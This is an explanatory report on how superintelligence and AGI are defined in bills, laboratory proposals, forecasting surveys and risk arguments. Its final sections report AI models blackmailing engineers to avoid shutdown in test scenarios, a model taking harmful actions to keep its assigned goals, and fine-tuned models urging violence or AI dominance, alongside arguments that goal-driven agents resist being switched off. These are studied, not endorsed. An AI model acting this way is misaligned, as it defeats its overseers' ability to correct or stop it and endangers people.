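Under this definition, a system need only match people, but it must also be autonomous and potentially able to improve itself. The self-improvement requirement is weak because it is so hedged. An AI would meet it if someone could easily modify it so that it might change itself in ways that could plausibly escape control.

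S.2938 would require anyone developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. It would not ban superintelligence. The Department of Energy would use the bill's definition of superintelligence only to decide what to look for and what to report to Congress, so developers would not have to decide whether their own systems qualified. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks it, showed no further action by June 2026.

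Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026. They published a summary but, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), had not yet released the full text. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives two definitions of superintelligence and would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system that meets either one.

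Their performance definition covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that someone could easily alter to reach that standard. The wording is almost the same as in S.2938, but it replaces "most" with "a broad range" and drops the requirements for autonomy and self-modification. The definition therefore covers human-level AI, and arguably systems some way below it, since a range can be broad without including most tasks.

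It isn't clear that Sanders and Casar intended to ban AI that only matches human intelligence. The press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". They also want a temporary pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. If human-level AI is permanently banned, ending the pause would not permit very much. The difference between "match" and "surpass" is important because people who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

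The disempowerment definition covers systems capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by bringing down or undermining the US government. It is based on this dangerous capability rather than on a comparison with human performance, so a system could meet it while being very bad at poetry or tax law.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, from the British campaign group ControlAI, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The "and" means the definition could be read as requiring the ability to defeat all four. The bill counts a system as AI only if it can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. This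 does not require machine learning, and a chatbot with fixed weights presumably qualifies because it adjusts to each conversation.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the bill, argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could wield. On that view, it makes sense to define superintelligence by whom it could defeat. The bill is unlikely to pass. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures.

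| Text | Level | Breadth | Comparator | Covers systems that still need modifying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperform | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Not mentioned |
| S.2938 | Match or exceed, with autonomy and possible self-modification | Most domains or tasks | Human performance, unspecified | Yes, if the change is easy |
| Sanders–Casar, performance | Match or exceed | A broad range of domains or tasks | Human performance, unspecified | Yes, if the change is easy |
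| Sanders–Casar, disempowerment | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | None required | Humanity | Not mentioned |
| UK bill | Able to do serious damage by defeating the authorities | None required | British state bodies | Not mentioned |

The words "can easily be modified" broaden the definition more than they seem to. For example, an adapter greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to the model. A developer who wanted to keep a system outside such a definition would have to consider every harness, tool and cheap round of extra training that a customer might add.

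### Two systems under each text

Suppose a company builds an office assistant that beats 95 per cent of professionals at drafting, analysis, programming and planning, but misreads diagrams and forgets each project when the session ends. Another company builds a program that can only break into computer networks, but does this well enough to shut down military communications.

| Text | Office assistant | Network attacker |
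|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | No |
| S.2938 | Doubtful | No |
| Sanders–Casar, performance | Almost certainly | No |
| Sanders–Casar, disempowerment | Not on these facts | Perhaps |
| UK bill | Not on these facts | Probably |

The assistant does not meet the Statement's definition, because some professionals still outperform it and it is bad at whole categories of task. It probably matches people in most domains, as S.2938 requires, but it forgets everything overnight, so it is poor at learning and would struggle to work alone for long. If a searchable file of notes fixed these problems, the assistant might count as easily modifiable. It is also an expert programmer, so it could plausibly alter its own software.

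Under the Sanders–Casar performance definition, office work surely counts as a broad range of tasks, and the assistant's weak vision doesn't matter. The company could object that "human performance" means the best human performance, which the assistant does not reach. Sanders and Casar do not specify which people they mean, so the company's executives would be risking prison over a product that reads bar charts less well than an ordinary adult can.

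The network attacker gets nearly the opposite results. Hardly anyone would ordinarily call it superintelligent, because it has only one skill. But someone who wants to prevent the overthrow of governments has more reason to worry about it than about the assistant. This is the best argument for definitions based on dangerous capabilities, though they have the drawback of applying the word "superintelligence" to narrow AI.

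### When all AI becomes "super intelligence"

President Trump used the term much more broadly on 22 September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would from now on call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* that Trump also promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it.

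The term has since appeared in at least one official document, a White House accord on super intelligence. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that laboratories agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for the safety of their systems.

A president's speech can't amend a statute, so American laws that define "artificial intelligence" still cover what they covered before. A bill with its own definition is also unlikely to be affected, because courts would use that definition rather than the president's. S.2938 and the Sanders–Casar summary both use the term "artificial superintelligence", which helps distinguish the terms.

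The renaming does more harm outside legal texts. "Superintelligence" used to mean only a small part of AI, made up of systems that do not yet exist. If the word now covers all AI, a call to ban superintelligence sounds like a call to ban even spam filters, and opponents can attack it on that basis. A company that promises to keep "super intelligence" under human control may mean only its present chatbot, in which case the promise does not cover systems that exceed human ability. Anyone who signs a petition or agreement that uses the word now has to check whether it is defined.

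### OpenAI's proposed limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, company leaders Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people" rather than banning it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

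OpenAI does suggest a measure, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts that text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 before seeing them. The product of these probabilities is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor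 would have a perplexity of 1. Since lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit would forbid scores below a certain value.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the main stage of training on text. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 4 gives a loss of 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 gives 0.69. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has dropped from about 2.7 to below about 2.2.

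Most of the progress over those four years is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores, which OpenAI measured on its own unpublished code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.70 in about eight months.

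Unlike "match or exceed", perplexity is something a laboratory can calculate. But it includes no comparison with people, although OpenAI's stated aim is to limit how far AI exceeds them. Human scores on the same task would not provide a useful baseline. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, people were worse at predicting the next token of web text than even a small version of GPT-3, which nobody considers superintelligent. Perplexity can therefore show how fast a laboratory's models are improving, but someone would have to decide separately which value is too far above human ability.

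### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The Japanese news report *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises these drawbacks.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to reason, write code and do other tasks. The report gives these figures for some OpenAI models, along with a general capability index where higher is better.

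| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is considerably more capable. Mowshowitz similarly points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model was far better at most things.

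Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift the score by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Even honest developers' scores are hard to compare, because models split words into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, the perplexity for that word is 4. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the word is just as likely, but the perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive limit would stop Anthropic first. Kaplan therefore has a commercial reason to dislike the measure. Calculating the score per character instead of per token would remove this distortion.

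Finally, a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could be a more dangerous way to make progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Anthropic worries laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

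In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (52 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. That is a serious weakness in a limit on superintelligence, though halving the speed would still be a large effect for a limit on a single measure.

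### Can anyone enforce a vague threshold?

A criminal ban must let people know in advance what is illegal. American courts can strike down criminal laws that ordinary people cannot understand, and the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance" could be challenged on those grounds because researchers disagree about whether existing systems already do this. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records an answer in the House of Lords that described the definition of superintelligence as a matter of ongoing debate. Developers also discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they could commit the offence before they knew that the model met the definition.

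Supporters can reply that courts often apply vague standards. Juries convict people of dangerous driving, for example, even though nobody can say exactly when driving becomes dangerous. Vagueness may even help a ban, because a company that risks dissolution will stay well below an uncertain threshold. But a company can't do that if its current product may already have crossed the threshold.

ControlAI's draft avoids much of the difficulty because it can apply before a superintelligence exists. It makes it an offence to develop a superintelligence, whether on purpose or recklessly, and names "precursor skills", including cyberattack and manipulating people. If a developer's work has materially improved one of these skills, the court presumes a substantial risk. An improvement is material if a relevant expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's ability, and ministers could specify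 tests that count as evidence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk when a reasonable person would not have.

Experts can test for these skills now, so this ban is much easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence alone. It is also much broader, because a model that gets better at finding flaws in its owner's software will usually get better at finding them in other people's. The draft separately prohibits work aimed at having AI systems do a substantial part of AI research without human approval at each stage, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Leading companies would probably have to change how they work long before they had a system that could defeat the police.

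By contrast, a perplexity limit sets an exact threshold, but perplexity may not be a reliable measure of capability. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model trained never to produce the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. They also worry that laboratories would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke the limit. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they expect people to notice flagrant cheating and amend the standard.

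An independent judge would also help with vague wording. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose could publish tests and rule on a model before its developer risked prison, which would answer much of the complaint about fair warning. But if the agency applied the performance definition as worded in the summary, its first cases would probably involve chatbots that millions of people already use.

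## How much do forecasts and public attitudes depend on the definition?

Nobody knows yet how a court would interpret "match" or "surpass" in a ban on superintelligence, but researchers have measured how similar changes in wording affect forecasts. In one large survey of AI researchers, the date by which machines would probably be able to do all human work was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations.

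### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those contacted, had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. One random group forecast *high-level machine intelligence*, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group forecast *full automation of labour*, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption, and exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

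Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves, so their dates are the years when the average probability reaches 50 per cent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw data and also gives the median answers.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
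|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| Average probability reaches 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| Average probability reaches 50% | 2047 | 2116 |
| Median answer: years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median answer: chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. Instead it was 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and 104 years in its 2022 survey. The 2023 respondents also thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem. That is three years longer than they gave it to do every task, even though those tasks presumably include mathematics.

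Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but point to two differences between the questions. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving their forecasts, respondents asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

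The assumption about disruption can't explain much by itself. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the task forecast reaches 80 per cent in 2110, the same year that the occupation forecast reaches 50 per cent. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would have to see a 37.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.5/0.8) of a disruption bad enough to prevent automation until then. Even with a risk that high from the start, the occupation forecast should reach about 31 per cent by 2047, but it does not reach 20 per cent until 2051.

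An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), suggests another explanation, that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs respondents named as likely to be among the last automated do not fit this very well. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, though the question about AI researchers may have prompted them to think of such jobs.

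Respondents may instead have forecast when employers would replace people, even though the question told them to ignore adoption. This is an easy mistake to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes the 2116 forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The form of the question affected forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Respondents asked how long it would be until machines had a 50 per cent chance of doing every task gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the chance that machines would do so within 20 years gave a median answer of 30 per cent. In the curves Grace and colleagues fitted, the 50 per cent date was 34 years away when respondents were asked for probabilities and 17 years away when they were asked for years.

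Respondents may have had a settled idea of human-level AI, with the two definitions describing different parts of it. Or many may have had no such idea until they opened the survey, and based their answers on whatever the wording brought to mind. The survey results can't show which is true, because different people answered the two questions and nobody had to explain what they were picturing. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. Asking the same people both questions, in random order, would be a better test, because anyone who noticed that their answers conflicted would have to say which they believed.

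Readers have mostly seen only one of the survey's dates. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He prefers to pool the two groups' answers, which gives 2073 with a different method of averaging. A single date makes selective reporting harder, but if the two groups were imagining different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

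### Definitions that set different milestones

Forecasters can reasonably give a later date when the definition demands more. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences. The median forecasts gave an even chance that within 25 years AI could automate 90 per cent of the tasks people are paid to do, and that within 50 years it could automate 99 per cent. Raising the threshold by nine percentage points therefore doubled the forecast time. A forecaster who says "nearly all tasks" without giving a percentage could mean either threshold.

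Sarma and colleagues list the main definitions of AGI that forecasters use. Besides the psychological tests and levels of autonomy described earlier, they include these:

| What the definition is about | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Economic tasks | AI does most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| Occupations | AI can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person |
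| Top experts | AI matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| AI research | AI automates all or nearly all of the work of developing AI |
| Scientific research | AI does original science at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment |
| Economic impact | AI changes the economy or society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

These milestones could come in almost any order. A company might automate AI research while its systems were still poor at most other jobs, since software research involves no physical work and its results are quick to check. Whether a system meets a definition based on economic impact depends on how fast people adopt it as well as on what it can do. METR, a research group that tests AI models, cites a 2025 report that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, equates true AGI with 10 per cent economic growth.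 By that standard, a system that could do every job would not be AGI if regulators kept it out of the workplace.

For this reason, Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

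Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. Mathematicians broadly agree on what would count as solving one of these problems, so the experts must have disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

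### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Its survey of April and May 2026 used a much more detailed definition than AI Impacts had. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI had to be a commercially available system that met two conditions:

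- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median among experts was 80 per cent. Panelists then estimated when this would happen if it did happen. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

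The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it does not mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying the two medians (0.8 × 0.5) gives about a 40 per cent chance by then. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent. The experts' conditional forecast is 50 per cent for 2050 and 75 per cent for 2065, so it would reach 62.5 per cent some time in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate, since the medians may come from different people.

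The experts' 2050 is close to AI Impacts' 2047, but the two surveys can't show whether expert opinion changed between 2023 and 2026. The newer definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and allows a machine to fail a tenth of tasks and cost more than a person. That should have brought the date forward, as should two and a half years of rapid progress. The requirement that the panel agree that AGI exists could have pushed it back. The panelists are also different people, and there is no good way to add up these effects.

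The choice of respondents can matter as much as the definition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes volunteers, many apparently early in AI careers, who made forecasts around the start of 2025. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90 per cent by 2040.

Forecasts of what a panel will agree on can be hard to interpret. In 2025 the institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, and the institute at first reported such answers as ordinary probabilities. It changed the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that announced the panel. An expected share of 23 per cent could mean a 23 per cent chance that everybody will recognise the scenario, or near certainty that events will be ambiguous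 and that about a quarter of the panel will judge them to be rapid.

Forecasting websites need criteria that somebody can check, and two sets of criteria on Metaculus give very different forecast dates. Matthew Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using suitable robotic hardware. An earlier question by another user, Anthony (2020), asks about a "weakly general" system, which must pass an easier Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on school mathematics and learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

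In October 2025, Metaculus's estimate was August 2027 for the weakly general system and October 2033 for the general one. The six-year gap is partly due to the requirement that the general system assemble a model car. A program that could do all office work would not meet Barnett's criteria unless it could also control robotic hands. Yet a system could meet all the criteria and still be unable to do most jobs, because none of them tests whether it can, for example, run a project for a month. Sarma and colleagues think that the need for checkable criteria makes Metaculus dates earlier than those in surveys, because narrow ones are easier to meet.

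### Calling the same system "AI", an "algorithm" or a "computer program"

Most people encounter the word "AI" without ever seeing a definition. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested the word's effect by changing only the name of a decision-making system. Their participants were adult native English speakers recruited online, more than three-quarters of them British.

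In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot". They rated what it referred to on six properties, without being told what it was for. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the alternatives, and more complex than a "computer" or an "automated system". They also rated it as more capable than "machine learning" or an "algorithm", so they did not treat AI and machine learning as synonyms. The choice of term explained 44 per cent of the variation in familiarity ratings, 18 per cent in capability ratings and 11 per cent in complexity ratings.

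The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather, reading X-rays and assessing job interviews. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suspect that once people had to compare the system with a human, they thought of it as "not a human", whatever it was called.

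In the second experiment, 622 people read about a workplace decision made by either a human manager or a system with one of six names. The manager or system either assigned a worker to check a piece of machinery or rated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Across both situations combined, people trusted the system more when it was called an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". They also considered it fairer when it was called an algorithm or a statistical model. A longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just found no effect of the name.

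No name got the best ratings for every task. The system described as a statistical model got the most favourable ratings of any for judging Chris's calls and the least favourable for assigning his work. A company could not count on gaining trust by dropping the word "AI". Nobody in the study rated "super intelligence", so the study gives little idea of how people will react to the American government's new name for the technology.

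Langer and colleagues also repeated an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, which found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager in assigning work. They got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but people trusted it significantly less than the manager when it had any of the other four names. They conclude that terminology can decide whether a finding replicates. That may be so, but one of those four names was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so something other than the name must also have differed between the studies.

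These reactions to the name need not be irrational, because participants knew almost nothing else about the system and "sophisticated statistical model" suggests something different from "robot". Langer and colleagues asked people to explain in their own words what the term meant, but the paper does not report the answers. Someone who distrusted "artificial intelligence" may have had a definition in mind, such as software that learns and so might behave unpredictably, or may only have been thinking of a film. An experimenter could test whether the word itself affects trust by explaining to all participants exactly how the system works and varying only its name.

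## Which arguments about AI risk depend on the definition?

Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on different definitions of AI. Some are about machines that outperform people, however they were built. Others are about machine learning and apply even to systems well below human level. Criminals also do harm with software that is neither superhuman overall nor, in principle, dependent on machine learning. People who define AI by performance level or by method are therefore also choosing, often without noticing, which of these dangers to consider.

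### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known argument from level comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and reasoned as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, so it can design better machines than people can.
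3. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

None of these steps mentions machine learning. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a huge artificial neural network and to learn from rewards and instruction, much as a child does, but this was a guess about engineering. He did not try to guess how ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones.

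The definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that it could design better machines, but not that the improvements would add up to an explosion, although Good thought an explosion unquestionable. His premises are consistent with improvement that levels off as well as improvement that accelerates. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some test of design ability and its first successor scores 110. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, no machine will ever reach 120, even though every machine is better than its designer. If each redesign instead adds 10 per cent, the score passes 1,000 after 25 rounds.

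Genewein and colleagues describe a still faster possibility, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow any real system well before that, but nobody knows when the slowdown would happen in AI research.

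The claim that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind" requires a common scale of intelligence, which is doubtful for minds with very different strengths. The self-improvement loop requires much less. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. A program that was superb at AI research but hopeless at law or poetry could start such a loop, and its successors would be better at AI research. Whether they would also be better at persuasion or military planning depends on how much those abilities improve along with skill at AI research. Good avoided that question in 1965 by starting with a machine that already excelled at every intellectual activity.

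A loop can also run slowly. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its new chips on computers that run on earlier chips, yet the company's growth has slowed. Vinding adds that even with a million times as many agents working to improve software, other bottlenecks would soon emerge, such as hardware production and energy. A defender of Good can answer that Intel's loop still depends on human engineers, who do not get faster.

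Their underlying disagreement is about how much progress comes from research and how much from manufacturing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5, and more efficient algorithms 3. Machines that did AI research could speed up the work on algorithms without waiting for a new factory, though they would still need computers to test their ideas.

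### Why a chess robot might refuse to stop

Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, argued that even a robot built to play chess could be dangerous. A robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it would then play no more games. It also has reasons to copy itself, acquire resources and stop anyone from changing its goal. Omohundro said he did not care whether such a system used neural nets, theorem provers or production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules.

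In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed this into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims, such as survival and keeping one's present goals, make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's argument does not depend on machine learning, since it covers agents whose goals were designed by programmers and emulated brains that inherited theirs from a person.

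The agent's level matters in two ways. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that it has these instrumental reasons, which is why Bostrom concentrates on superintelligence. The agent must also be able to overcome people who try to stop it, which means beating them at whatever decides the conflict, perhaps hacking or persuasion. This does not require a common scale, and a machine that was worse than us at most things might still win.

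Whether resistance makes sense also depends on the alternatives. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Suppose the chess robot has a 10 per cent chance of fighting off its owner and playing 1,000 more games, and will play none if it fails. Resistance then yields 100 games on average, so it promotes the goal compared with giving in to an owner who is certain to scrap the robot. But if a cooperative robot has a 20 per cent chance of returning to service for another 1,000 games, cooperation yields 200 on average, and resistance sets the goal back by comparison.

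Models far short of superintelligence have already behaved this way in tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's companion post, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, gives a rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. It is encouraging that training can stop the behaviour in a test like this one, but a test covers only the situations its designers thought of.

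Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied what lies behind such rates. They gave an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing harm. More important goals pushed the model towards harm, and more severe harms pushed it towards refusal. Simply adding these two effects together explained over half of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had held back. They also split the usual statistic into two parts:

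rate of harmful action = chance of reaching a decision × chance that the decision is harmful

Suppose two models each do harm in 10 runs out of 100. The first reaches a decision in every run and refuses in the other 90. The second reaches a decision in only 20 runs and chooses harm in half of them. The harm rates are equal, but the second model is five times as likely to choose harm when it reaches a decision. When Qwen had to act in simulated environments, such as a mailbox that it searched for the relevant facts, low harm rates came mostly from runs in which it never reached a decision. A more capable model with the same preferences could therefore do more harm, because it would reach a decision in more runs.

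### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Programmers who write a system's rules by hand can read those rules. Developers who train a system choose the data and rewards, and the training procedure sets the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour.

One reason is that different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. After release, circumstances may change so that the goals call for different actions. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* if the system then competently pursues a goal nobody intended.

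Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In one, they trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, and the network had learned something closer to "go right".

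Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results, but the researchers knew which two goals they had to tell apart. In another of their experiments, a network that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Developers of a general assistant would have to foresee a vast number of such ambiguities.

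Language models provide more recent evidence, some of it of a different kind. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave people. The original model never did this. The rate was about 50 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching.

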